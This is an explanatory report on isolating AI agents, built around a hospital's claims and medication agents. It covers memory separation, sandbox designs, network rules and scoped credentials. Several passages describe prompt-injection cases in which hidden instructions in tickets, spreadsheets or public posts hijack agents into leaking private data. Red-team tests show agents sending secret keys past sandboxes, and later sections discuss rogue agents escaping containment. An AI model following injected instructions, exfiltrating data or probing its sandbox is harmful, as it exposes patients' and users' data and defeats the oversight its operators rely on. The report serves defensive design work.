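Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version that had the same features but no isolation, using 1,598 attacks. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, always with a warning. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an attack on IsolateGPT also needs the user's approval. Between zero and about 120 attacks would have succeeded, depending on how many requests the user approved. Wu and colleagues did not test how real users respond, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them out of habit.

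Two of the demonstrations in the IsolateGPT paper involved no attacker. In one, a user mentioned recent heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma while booking a doctor's appointment, and later asked for a flight. The system without isolation sent the medical details to the travel application. IsolateGPT first asked the user for permission to share data, and when the user refused, they had to type in the booking details by hand. In the other, the user had installed a fiction-writing application and one for diagnosing symptoms. When the user asked about fatigue and persistent pain, the system without isolation mixed a story into its answer because its context contained both applications' instructions. IsolateGPT used only the diagnostic application.

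Isolation did not make the answers less accurate. On the test tasks that involved applications, both systems got the same share right, between 95% and 100% depending on the type of task. IsolateGPT was slower, though, mainly because each application had to plan separately:

- For about three quarters of all queries, the extra time was under 30%.
- Queries that needed one application took 39 seconds on average instead of 32.
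- Queries that needed several applications took 65 seconds instead of 30.
- In a sample of the queries, the cost was 1.85 times as high.

These times exclude waiting for human approval, since the researchers approved all permissions automatically. They also come from an older model and an unoptimised prototype, so the ratios are more informative than the seconds. The claims and medication agents work alone most of the time, so the single-application figure is the most relevant, and seven extra seconds would hardly matter to a discharge. It is harder to say whether this is the best design for the money, because researchers rarely make the necessary comparisons. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that isolation designs and permission systems are almost never tested against each other on the same tasks.

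### Separate stores or one filtered store

Separate contexts don't help much if both agents fill them from the same memory. The hospital can give each domain its own database and search index, or it can keep one shared store and filter what each agent gets back. Filtering relies on each record having a label that identifies its owner.

A filter that never returns a forbidden record can still make a search miss a permitted one. Most agent memories search by meaning. Software converts each passage and the query into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings have similar lists, and returns the few passages closest to the query, say five. Suppose the medication agent searches for "penicillin reaction, patient 4471", and the five closest passages are billing letters about a claim for treating that reaction. The doctor's allergy note comes sixth. If the system picks the top five and then removes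 finance's passages, the medication agent gets nothing. Removing finance's passages before picking the top five would put the allergy note first.

In the first case, finance has affected medicine by the definition of noninterference, even though the medication agent read none of finance's text. Separate indexes prevent this. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that selects candidates by meaning before it applies the access policy, so it could have this problem unless the candidate list is long.

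Margalit and colleagues, some of whom work for the company whose service they tested, also measured how well filtering works. Within one customer's account, they set up four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stored two secrets, and all 24 agents then searched for all eight. Of the 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 returned the secret. Of the 28 that should have succeeded, 4 missed it. But in a separate test of the same service, agents from outside a group made 80 searches for its facts and found none. The hospital should not, then, take one test that finds no leaks as proof that a filter works.

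The function that fetches a record by its identifier had another gap. It checked only which customer owned the record, although the service had already established which agent was asking, so an agent with access only to its own group's records could fetch another group's. The company fixed this the next day, and none of 36 forbidden requests succeeded in a new test.

Other memory systems have had similar faults. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a product called AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users. According to a later bug report, a search function shared by all its agents lacked a filter. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a fault in a system that used a model to extract short facts from agents' notes. The extracted facts lost their owner's label, and the system made unlabelled facts available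 to everyone. If an agent called Alice noted a private meeting, every other agent could find it. The developers fixed this with one line of code before any outside user was exposed.

Filters work when programmers apply them everywhere. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites experiments with synthetic users in which splitting the store, filtering by owner, and checking the owner of each returned record all stopped the leak. Separate stores are safer when somebody makes a mistake. If a programmer forgets a filter in a shared store, the search returns other people's records, whereas forgetting to connect the medication agent to a separate store makes the search return nothing, which somebody soon notices. Separate stores cost more to run, and the hospital has to copy documents that both domains need, such as its list of approved medicines. For two domains, the extra expense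 and copying seem reasonable. Filtering is more practical within a domain, where there may be hundreds of users.

### Contamination without an attacker

A shared memory can cause errors even when every record in it is accurate and every reader has permission to see it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent saves one user's reasonable request and later applies it to another user. In the paper's opening example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When the next user asks about last year, meaning the previous calendar year, the agent silently applies the first user's definition and gives the wrong number.

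The researchers tested two kinds of system using GPT-4o. The first answers questions about hospital records in two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, by writing queries, and saves each question and its solution in a memory that all users share. The second is an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace, where users share the whole conversation history. The researchers wrote 34 harmless interactions, such as a request to round costs, and paired each with up to three later tasks from other users. They ran every later task with and without the earlier interaction in memory, which applies the noninterference test to a single event.

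| System | Answers changed by the earlier interaction | After cleaning the memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-III | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57.4% | 6% |

Error rates in everyday use would be much lower, because the researchers designed each interaction to cause an error if the agent reused it, and picked later tasks on related subjects that the agent normally got right. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. The experiment is still good evidence that permissions alone do not prevent this kind of failure, since nobody read or wrote anything without authorisation.

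The cleaning step used a model to rewrite each interaction before saving it, removing personal preferences and local definitions. It worked well in the Slack workspace, where the memory was plain conversation. On the clinical databases, it cleaned the text but not the saved code. If a user had asked for rounded costs, it removed the request but left the rounding command in the code, and the agent copied that command for the next user.

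Many of the errors were hard to spot. On eICU, 98% of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers that looked normal, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, 59% were wrong answers. In the hospital group, a billing clerk might tell a shared assistant that "current medicines" means those billed in the past 30 days. If the medication agent later used that definition, it could miss a blood thinner that the patient had collected as a three-month supply, with no visible sign of an error.

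Larger models also seem to be vulnerable to contamination across sessions. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters and found it in all of them, at rates from 20% to 100%. The rate fell to zero when no name linked the stored material to the later session. Models tended to correct false facts that conflicted with their training. A medication agent can't rely on this, because its model's training contains nothing about patient 4471's weight or allergies that could correct a false entry.

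### Errors that survive a summary

Runtimes often summarise old text to save space, and a summary can make a bad entry harder to recognise. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases in which summarising transforms harmful material that the agent later reuses. For example, an insurer's letter might say, "Our file shows no drug allergies for this patient." After one summary this could become "insurer reports no allergies", and after another, "no allergies", which looks like a medical finding. Deleting the letter would not remove this summary, and a filter for suspicious wording would not flag it.

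*Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that an error like this spreads easily in a shared store because each agent trusts what the store contains. It proposes that a write to shared memory may keep or narrow the group of agents that can use the information, but must never silently widen it. Under this rule, a summary of the hospital's finance notes stays in finance, whichever model wrote it. The medication agent's summaries should also keep the source of each statement, so that a pharmacist can tell whether it came from an insurer's file or a doctor's examination.

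### What separated agents lose

The strongest reason to share memory is that agents can learn from one another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on a web-navigation test with four models. Access to procedures learned by other users' agents raised the share of steps that agents completed correctly by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, compared with using their own memories alone. The gain would probably be smaller for an established agent, because sharing helps most when an agent has little relevant experience, and the test excluded the user's own experience of the same website.

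The researchers also tried sharing other users' preferences, marked as optional hints. On a coding test, this lowered the scores of three of the four models compared with separate memories. Gemma's score fell from 56.24 to 50.05 out of 100, whereas sharing only procedures raised it slightly, to 57.63. So what agents share matters a great deal, and labeling a preference as someone else's does not reliably stop a model from applying it.

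*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) examines the privacy side of the same trade-off. Its 265 scenarios include hospital discharges in which a doctor, a physiotherapist and a social worker each hold a fact that the decision may depend on. Every task could be solved without improper disclosure. Dividing the data among separate agents cut disclosures considerably, but largely because the agents shared less of everything. They also completed fewer tasks correctly. In the discharge case, an agent that never hears from the social worker may not learn that the patient has support at home.

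For the hospital group, these results favour sharing within a domain. Medication agents on different wards can usefully exchange procedures, but an agent that bills insurers has few that would help them prescribe. A gain of a few percentage points would not justify giving finance workflows a way to affect every prescription.

Facts about patients are harder to handle. Suppose an insurer's letter mentions paying for a patient's treatment for a severe penicillin reaction at another hospital three years ago. The claims agent saves a note about this in finance's memory. The isolation works as designed, so the medication agent cannot see the note. The patient's record at this hospital lists no allergies, so the medication agent prepares a prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, which could kill the patient.

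A common memory might have prevented this, but not reliably, because the search could miss the note or a summary could drop the word "severe". An allergy belongs in the patient's record, in a field that the medication agent has to read before every prescription. The claims agent therefore needs a way to report a suspected allergy to a pharmacist, who can check it and add it to the record. In the definition of noninterference, this report would be one of the named commands that finance may use to affect medicine. The hospital has to decide in advance which facts can be reported this way. Allergies, pregnancy and medicines from other hospitals are obvious candidates, but any fact that nobody thinks to list will stay in finance.

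## Sandboxes for the code that agents run

Separate contexts and stores keep finance's text away from the medication agent's model, but agents also write and run programs. Suppose an insurer sends a spreadsheet of payments and the claims agent writes a Python script to add them up. Nobody reads the script before it runs. It may contain a mistake or load a tampered package, or a hidden line in the spreadsheet may have changed what the model wrote. If the runtime starts the script under an account that the medication agent also uses, the script can open every file that agent can.

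The script needs only /work/payments.csv and should not be able to open /clinic/drafts/4471.txt, the draft prescription for patient 4471. Four common sandbox designs can enforce this. They differ mainly in how much software the script shares with the rest of the machine.

### A restricted process

In the lightest design, the script runs as an ordinary process on the machine's own kernel (the host kernel), but with fewer rights. Linux, the operating system on most servers, has three mechanisms for this. Namespaces give a process its own view of the system, including its folders and network connections. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Landlock limits the process to listed folders and, in recent versions, to listed network ports.

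When the script opens the payments file, the following happens:

1. The script makes an "open" system call to the host kernel.
2. The seccomp filter checks the type of call and allows it, because almost every program has to open files. The filter cannot check the file's name, since the call contains only the memory address of the name.
3. The kernel looks up the name in the script's namespace. If the namespace has no /clinic folder, a request for the draft prescription fails here.
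4. Landlock compares the file's location with the permitted folders.
5. The kernel opens the file and returns a number that the script uses to read it.

Containers work in much the same way. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing technologies* describes them as the most widely used way to isolate applications, and says they combine namespaces with control groups, which limit how much memory and processor time a program can use. A container looks like a separate machine from the inside, but all containers on a machine share the host kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the whole machine, including the other containers. Seccomp reduces the number of flaws a script can exploit by blocking some system calls, but it doesn't protect against flaws in the calls the script is allowed to make.

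*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox of this type for AI agents that needs no administrator rights. The host kernel enforces the fixed rules, and a small supervisor program makes the decisions that depend on what the script is doing, such as whether it may connect to a particular address. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it instead checked the address in the script's memory and let the kernel continue, another part of the script could change the address before the kernel read it again.

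On a small workstation, a trivial program took about 6 milliseconds to run in Sandlock, and the sandbox accounted for 5 of them. The same program took about 44 times as long in Docker, a popular container system. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox. In Docker, it ran at about 76% of its speed without a sandbox. These are the authors' own figures, and Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock.

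Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions, and Sandlock handled all ten correctly. This shows that the rules work as written, but a determined attacker might still get around them. The design assumes that the host kernel has no exploitable flaws, and Wang and Zheng recommend virtual machines when hostile customers share a computer.

### A second kernel that runs as a program

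gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts another kernel between the script and the host kernel. This extra kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program without special privileges. As Docker explains on its blog, the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own versions of Linux's file, network and memory functions. The script's request for payments.csv therefore goes to the Sentry, which looks up the file. If the Sentry needs the real disk, it makes a restricted request to the host kernel.

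The script and the rest of the machine still share the host kernel, but the script cannot call it directly. A flaw in the Sentry could give an attacker control of the Sentry and any files open to it. To go further, the attacker would normally also need a flaw in one of the few host kernel functions that the Sentry may use. Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems, points out that this makes gVisor's own correctness critical.

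The detour slows down programs that make many system calls. Wang and Zheng also mention compatibility problems with software build tools, some of which depend on subtle Linux behavior. Adding up a spreadsheet takes few system calls, so the slowdown would hardly matter to the claims agent. The design is already widely used. According to Pillar Security, the cloud company Modal runs more than 20,000 containers on gVisor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company's chat product runs code in gVisor containers, with a separate file system for each session.

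### A small virtual machine

Amazon's Firecracker gives the script a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory, disk and kernel. The processor adds another layer of address translation, so the virtual machine's kernel cannot reach the host's memory, just as one process cannot reach another's.

The script's "open" call goes to the virtual machine's own kernel, which finds payments.csv on the simulated disk. If the contents are not yet in memory, this kernel requests blocks of the disk by number. Firecracker, running as a process on the host, reads those blocks from the storage that represents the disk. The host kernel never receives the name "payments.csv". The draft prescription is not on the simulated disk, so keeping the script away from it does not depend on an administrator setting permissions correctly.

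If the script exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel, it gains control only of its own virtual machine. To get out, it would have to exploit a second flaw, this one in Firecracker, the host's virtualization code or the processor. The virtual machines still share that hardware and software. None of the four designs removes the timing channels in the processor's caches.

Pillar Security rates small virtual machines as the strongest of the designs it compares, but notes that they are more complex to operate and that services often limit session length. Each virtual machine also needs memory for its own kernel, which matters more to a cloud company with thousands of customers than to a hospital with two domains.

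### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a program format that has no instruction for making a system call. A WebAssembly engine translates the program into instructions for the processor and confines the program to its own block of memory. The program can affect anything outside that block only through functions that the surrounding application gives it.

To open payments.csv, the script calls one of these functions with a reference to the /work folder and the file's name. The engine checks that the name does not lead out of the folder and then makes the system call itself. If the application provides no function for opening files, the script cannot open any.

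The engine usually runs inside the application's process, on the host kernel. A flaw in the engine could therefore expose that process's memory, which would be serious if the process were a runtime holding both agents' contexts. The hospital could reduce this risk by running the engine in its own restricted process.

WebAssembly's main practical limit is which software it can run. In the Hacker News thread *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, shayonj argued that it is not yet viable for arbitrary code, because ordinary Python needs an interpreter and extensions compiled for WebAssembly. A commenter replied that several such interpreters already exist. Willison (2026), a software developer who has tried many sandboxes, packaged a small version of Python for WebAssembly and reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out of the sandbox. This evidence is encouraging but informal. The payments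 script would probably run, but a medical library with its own compiled parts might not.

### How much start-up time matters

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Measurement by Wang and Zheng |
| Docker container | About 260 ms | 44 times Sandlock's time, on the same computer |
| Daytona, a container service | 90 ms | Figure from Pillar Security |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Figure that Wang and Zheng list but did not test |
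| Firecracker | 100 to 150 ms | Lower figure from Wang and Zheng, again untested; higher figure from Pillar Security for the service E2B |

Only the Sandlock and Docker figures come from the same computer, so the table gives the rough size of the delays rather than a ranking. A WebAssembly program has no operating system to start, so its delay depends mostly on how much code the engine has to load and translate. For a Python script, that code includes the interpreter.

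Wang and Zheng argue that container delays become noticeable because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would add about 8 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for Sandlock. But the hospital could start one virtual machine for the whole task, which would take 100 to 150 milliseconds, and run every command inside it. Wang and Zheng estimate that a single call to a language model takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds. Start-up time is therefore a poor reason for the hospital to choose weaker isolation between finance and medicine.

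The designs also work well together. A virtual machine can separate the claims task from the medical domain, while restricted processes inside it separate the steps of the task. Wang and Zheng recommend such a split because an agent is especially vulnerable when one context combines private data, outside text and a way to send messages out. Sandlock can run a task as a chain of processes with different rights. For example, one process could read the insurer's letter without access to patient files or the network, then pass the figures to another process that can access the patient files.

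This limits what each process can do, but not what it passes on. A hijacked process could still pass on a weight of 44 instead of 20, and the next process could not detect the error.

### Outbound network rules

A script that can read patient records and contact any address on the internet can send the records anywhere. The usual protection is to block all outgoing connections except those on a list. The most basic lists specify addresses and port numbers, which distinguish the services on one computer. More detailed lists also specify the website, the page and the type of request.

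*Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) gives an example policy for OpenShell, a sandbox from the chip company Nvidia. The policy lets the download program curl read from GitHub's programming interface and blocks everything else. OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when the sandbox starts, but administrators can change the network rules while an agent is running. During an attack, the hospital could therefore cut off the claims agent's connections without stopping the agent or losing its work.

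Enforcing detailed rules requires software that can read the traffic, so Sandlock uses a proxy, a program that relays connections, to check each web request against the rules. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can check the page and request type only if the program in the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate. Otherwise it can check only the destination. Sandlock also looks up each permitted website's numerical address once at the start, so that nobody can later redirect the name to a different computer. When the supervisor handles each message, a round trip takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible difference next to the time a model call takes.

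A permitted destination can still receive data it shouldn't. Willison notes that Anthropic had missed one such route, the file service on its own web address. The hospital could have the same problem if it let the claims agent use a general document-sharing site, because an attacker can open an account there too. An address that belongs only to the insurer is safer. Some proxies can also insert credentials into requests as they leave, so the script never holds them.

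Besides limits on internet access, the hospital's claims sandbox needs to have no route to the medical domain's servers. Otherwise, a script could reach them over the internal network.

### What to erase before reuse

Some platforms save start-up time by keeping a sandbox running and giving it to the next task. AI Engineer has a heading in its guide to sandboxes that warns, "Reuse is not reset." Before another task can safely use the sandbox, the platform has to clear

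- files, including temporary files and downloaded packages,
- background processes that the last task started,
- the memory of any interpreter that is still running,
- credentials and other settings, and
- open network connections.

Even when all the files are clean, it is easy to miss a change left in a running Python interpreter. Suppose a billing script changes a rounding function there so that it rounds amounts to two decimal places, with half-cents rounded up. If the medication agent's next script used the same interpreter, a dose of 0.025 mg of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, would become 0.03 mg, which is 20% too much.

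Deleting the sandbox and starting a new one from a clean copy is simpler, and it can be fast. Sandlock can load an interpreter once and then copy the process about 1,900 times per second. Each copy starts clean if the platform makes it before any patient's data arrives. The hospital might accept reusing a sandbox within one claims task, but saving a fraction of a second wouldn't justify reusing a finance sandbox for medical work.

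Deleting a sandbox, like clearing a context, leaves the agent's long-term memory, skills and shared documents unchanged. Docker's *17,600 Actions* therefore recommends controlling every place where an agent can write data that outlasts its sandbox.

### What a snapshot can and cannot restore

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's state that the operator can restore if a task goes wrong. Sandlock has a version of this for files, which leaves the originals unchanged while a script runs and puts every change in a separate layer. When the script reads a file, Sandlock checks this layer first, then the originals. When the script finishes, the operator can merge the changes into the originals, discard them or keep them for inspection.

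If a script has deleted half of the claims folder, the operator discards the layer and the folder is intact. But if it has already sent a payment, the money is in somebody else's account. Restoring the files can even make matters worse:

1. The platform takes a snapshot.
2. The claims agent's script tells the bank to refund an insurer $1,800, and records the refund in a local file.
3. A later step fails, and the platform restores the snapshot.
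4. The script runs again, finds no record of the refund and sends another $1,800.

The medical version is more dangerous. The medication agent might tell a dispensing cabinet to release a patient's tablets, and a nurse might give them to the patient. If the platform then restored a snapshot taken before the order, the agent would have no record of the order and could place it again, and the patient could get a double dose.

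Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock can undo changes to files but not messages sent over the network. They suggest a future version that would hold outgoing web requests until the operator approves the script's results. This would work for a notification that needs no answer, but not for a script that needs the bank's reply before it can continue. Once sent, a request still could not be taken back. They also cite research showing that attackers can exploit rollback itself.

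The hospital should therefore keep its record of payments and dispensed drugs where restoring a snapshot can't overwrite it. Each order also needs a unique number that any retry must reuse, so the bank or pharmacy can refuse the duplicate. Docker recommends explicit authorization for actions that are destructive or affect outside systems, but doesn't recommend human approval for every routine step.

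### Comparisons of sandbox products

Buyers have little independent evidence about how well these products work. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported tests of four sandboxes against six types of attack: reading a file of secret keys, reading outside the working folder, writing or deleting outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out, and running dangerous commands. TNG made two of the four sandboxes. The testers told agents running on Claude models to attack a dummy project and turned off the agents' permission checks so that only the sandbox could stop them.

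| Product | What it stopped | What it did not stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Forbidden writes | Reading files and using the network; the agent sent the secret keys to an outside server |
| Nono | Depended on its settings | On Linux, reading one secret file in a permitted folder; network limits needed careful configuration |
| OMAC (TNG's own) | Reading the keys, and reading or writing outside the folder; network traffic went through a proxy | TNG names no specific failure |
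| Docker-based container (TNG's own) | Reading the keys, reaching the host's files and unrestricted network use | Deleting all the files inside the container |

TNG Technology Consulting concluded that no product blocked every attack, but that any of them was better than no sandbox. TNG had an interest in the result and did not explain which attack OMAC failed to stop. The findings also reflect the settings and versions that TNG tested, so they are weak evidence of which design is strongest.

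For the hospital, sending secret keys to an outside server is more serious than deleting the container's files. Nobody can undo the disclosure, but the deletion damages only a disposable copy if the originals are stored elsewhere. A list of permitted commands would not have been a reliable safeguard. Wang and Zheng warn that a program can evade checks on its name, and Willison prefers to assume that an agent's command could do anything its process is allowed to do.

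Another security company, Kudelski Security, compared Nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published in November. Nono restricts a process on the host kernel, whereas Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use small virtual machines. Only Nono also appears in TNG's tests, so buyers cannot combine the two comparisons into one ranking.

### Actions outside the sandbox

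A sandbox restricts only the code inside it. Willison recommends keeping the agent outside and sending in only the code it wants to run. The sandbox then doesn't contain the agent's context or credentials, so a script that takes it over can't read them there. But the agent's other tools are outside too, like the third-party tools that a user connects to Codex. If the medication agent submits a prescription for 660 mg instead of 300 mg, the runtime or a remote prescribing service executes the call, so the sandbox can't stop it.

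Putting the entire agent inside a sandbox helps only partly. The sandbox can block the medication agent's connection to the prescribing service, but the agent needs that connection to do its job, so other checks have to control which patients and doses it may submit. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, makes the same point about the assistant that interfered with gym bookings. The assistant's permissions limited which service it could contact, but not whose reservation it could change.

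### Are sandboxes enough for highly capable agents?

Security incidents at AI companies in mid-2026 led to a public dispute about whether sandboxing is enough to contain rogue agents. Green (2026), writing as a cryptographer, describes the post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments.

In July, the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, argued that the sandboxes were so poor that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped them with the right tools. If he is right, preventing escapes is largely an engineering problem, because an agent can get out only through a particular flaw or wrong setting, which engineers can find and fix. Relying on the model's good behaviour instead is risky at scale, because even rare failures add up.

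Others doubt that ordinary sandboxes can be good enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses a researcher's view that a standard virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills, because it has too much software to attack, including even the simulated display. This argument is weaker against stripped-down virtual machines like Firecracker, which leave out most of the simulated devices, but it is still a good reason not to treat any virtual machine as unbreakable. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, adds that customers cannot tell a good sandbox from a bad one, so better products alone would not solve the problem. Customers would also need a way to test the barrier.

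Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely treated these incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. They look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity. Booth (2026) reports in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* that the two sides also disagree about who gets to decide whether AI is safe. Anthropic allows for both sides' concerns in an account of its own products, which divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A sandbox mainly limits the damage. Anthropic finds that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access.

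Several commentators also want closer monitoring. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), warns against judging the risk only once, at the start of a long task, because an agent can gain new abilities and tools along the way. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls for systems with observable behaviour and limits that people can test, as reported in *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026). Monitoring can catch an agent that is probing its sandbox, but it may do so too late to prevent a payment or the dispensing of a drug.

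Moving the medication agent to its own machine is a relatively cheap way to address the worry about virtual machines, and the hospital may need to do it anyway to meet its timing limits. A script that broke out of the claims agent's virtual machine would then still have to cross the network to reach the medication agent.

Green argues that agents in separate sandboxes, even on separate computers, can leave instructions for one another in a service they share, and that those instructions can change what the recipients do. Green points out that email, Slack or shared documents could carry such instructions between ordinary assistants, and that a self-spreading attack would need little else. In the hospital, an instruction hidden in an insurer's letter could lead the claims agent to copy it into the shared document store, where the medication agent would later read it. Both agents would have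 used only files and services that their sandboxes allow.

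## Credentials, tools and permissions

A sandbox limits which services an agent's code can contact, but each service handles a request largely according to the credential sent with it. Suppose the hospital runs its claims agent and its medication agent on separate machines, in unbreakable sandboxes, and gives both a key that can read and write patient 4471's record. The claims agent can still change the child's weight from 20 to 44, and the medication agent will then calculate a dose of 660 mg instead of 300 mg, even though neither sandbox has failed.

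### Authority and least privilege

An agent's authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other software. Its permissions cover only what it may do directly. An agent with few permissions can therefore have broad authority if it can call tools with many permissions.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of ways privileged programs can affect each other. Under this principle, the claims agent could read the treatment codes of patients with an open claim and write to the claims system, but could not access patients' weights or prescriptions.

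The principle is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs. A billing program needs the same fields every time, so an administrator can work out its permissions once. An agent's needs depend on its task and on what it reads along the way, so an administrator may be tempted to give it one credential that covers everything it might do. AuthZed, which sells permission software, describes a test in which researchers used such a credential with GitHub's connector for AI assistants. A malicious message on a public project hijacked the assistant, whose credential also covered private projects. The assistant then copied private code and salary information to a public page.

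### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a program that misused its own authority on someone else's behalf. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, had permission to write to the system folder where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same folder. A user who had no permission to write to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler did have permission, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing data. The compiler had no way to indicate that it was writing the statistics on the company's authority and the debugging output on the user's.

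The hospital could have the same problem with a scheduling tool. Patient 4471, a child, is due to take an antibiotic for ten days and see a doctor on the last day. Doctors want to see patients when a course ends, so the tool has permission to edit prescriptions to keep the two dates together. The claims agent can't edit prescriptions, but it can ask the tool to move appointments. It asks for an earlier appointment because the insurer pays only for follow-up visits within five days. The tool moves the appointment to day five and shortens the antibiotic course to match. The prescribing service accepts the change because the request is valid and comes from the scheduling tool. The child now gets half the treatment, even though every permission check worked correctly and there was no attack.

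An agent can also be the deputy. Willison (2025) summarises a demonstrated attack on Atlassian's connector for AI assistants, in which an outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee asks an AI tool to process the ticket, the tool follows those instructions with the employee's privileges and can send internal data to the outsider in a reply to the ticket.

### An identity, a token or a proxy

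The hospital could give each workflow its own identity instead of running everything under one platform account. When the claims workflow starts, an identity service issues it a short-lived credential that names it as "claims". The runtime attaches this credential to the agent's request, and the scheduling tool verifies it. If the tool then contacts the prescribing service under its own name, the request identifies only "scheduling", and the service shortens the antibiotic course as before. If the tool also passes on the original identity, the request identifies "scheduling, on behalf of claims". The service can then require both to have permission, and reject the request because claims does not. This check fails if even one tool drops the caller's name. Separate identities also let the logs show which workflow started each change.

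A token limited to one action and one patient avoids that weakness, because the authority travels with the request:

1. The claims agent's runtime asks a token service for permission to move patient 4471's follow-up appointment.
2. The token service checks that the claims workflow may do this. It then signs a token that lists the action, the patient and an expiry time a few minutes away.
3. The runtime sends the token to the scheduling tool with the request. The tool has no write access of its own and has to present the token for every change.
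4. The calendar accepts the token and moves the appointment.
5. The prescribing service finds no permission to edit prescriptions in the token, and refuses.

Hardy's own solution was similar in that callers should pass the authority for each file along with its name. This approach requires rewriting the scheduling tool, which must also handle a half-finished job. It should cancel the new appointment and report the conflict to a member of staff, since otherwise the follow-up would fall in the middle of the course.

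The hospital could also keep the keys in a proxy. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key. The proxy identifies the workflow by the connection the request arrived on, checks the request against that workflow's rules, adds the key and forwards the request. Since the key never enters the context or the sandbox, an injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal it. Software that holds its own keys can leak them. Rashidi lists a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let a malicious project steal data, including the user's Anthropic keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted the project. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

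A hijacked agent can still use any access the proxy provides, even though it can't copy the key. The proxy would not have protected the antibiotic course either, because the claims agent's request to move an appointment was legitimate and the harmful call came from the scheduling tool. If the proxy adds the same powerful key to every workflow's requests, it becomes a confused deputy itself.

| Remedy | Does the antibiotic course stay at ten days? | What a hijacked claims agent could still do |
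| --- | --- | --- |
| An identity for each workflow | Only if the scheduling tool passes the identity on and the prescribing service checks it | Anything the claims workflow may do |
| A token for one action and one patient | Yes, if the tool has no write access of its own | Move this patient's appointment until the token expires |
| A proxy that holds the key | Not by itself | Anything the proxy's rules allow, but only through the proxy |

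Workflow identities, a token service and a proxy work best together. The token service needs the identities to decide which tokens each workflow may have, and the proxy can hold the tokens. If the hospital could make only one change, it should probably remove the scheduling tool's standing permission, because that permission caused the harm.

Credentials, tools and permissions don't check whether a permitted change is correct. A token that lets the medication agent prescribe a painkiller for patient 4471 allows either 300 mg or 660 mg, unless it also limits the dose.

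### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A permission can stop being appropriate soon after someone grants it. The AI note-taker in the Ontario hospital still had access to meetings fifteen months after its physician had left. *Always-On Agents* points out that usually nothing alerts anyone when a user's consent has expired but the agent's permission has not. Only 72 of the 435 works in that survey deal with authority.

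*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies a version of this problem within a single task, where an agent needs a file for one part but keeps access to it for the rest. The paper proposes PORTICO, a monitor between a coding agent and its tools. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract listing what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each later permission, and what it may never do.

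In the hospital, an insurer might ask for proof that patient 4471 had an operation. Under PORTICO, the claims agent would answer as follows:

1. The agent starts with access to the claim and the treatment codes. Under the contract, it may request the operation note if an insurer queries a claim.
2. The agent requests the note. The monitor checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for reading this note during this subtask.
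3. The agent reads the note through the handle and replies to the insurer.
4. The claims system records the reply. The monitor treats this record as the end of the subtask, cancels the handle and removes it from the options that the model sees next.
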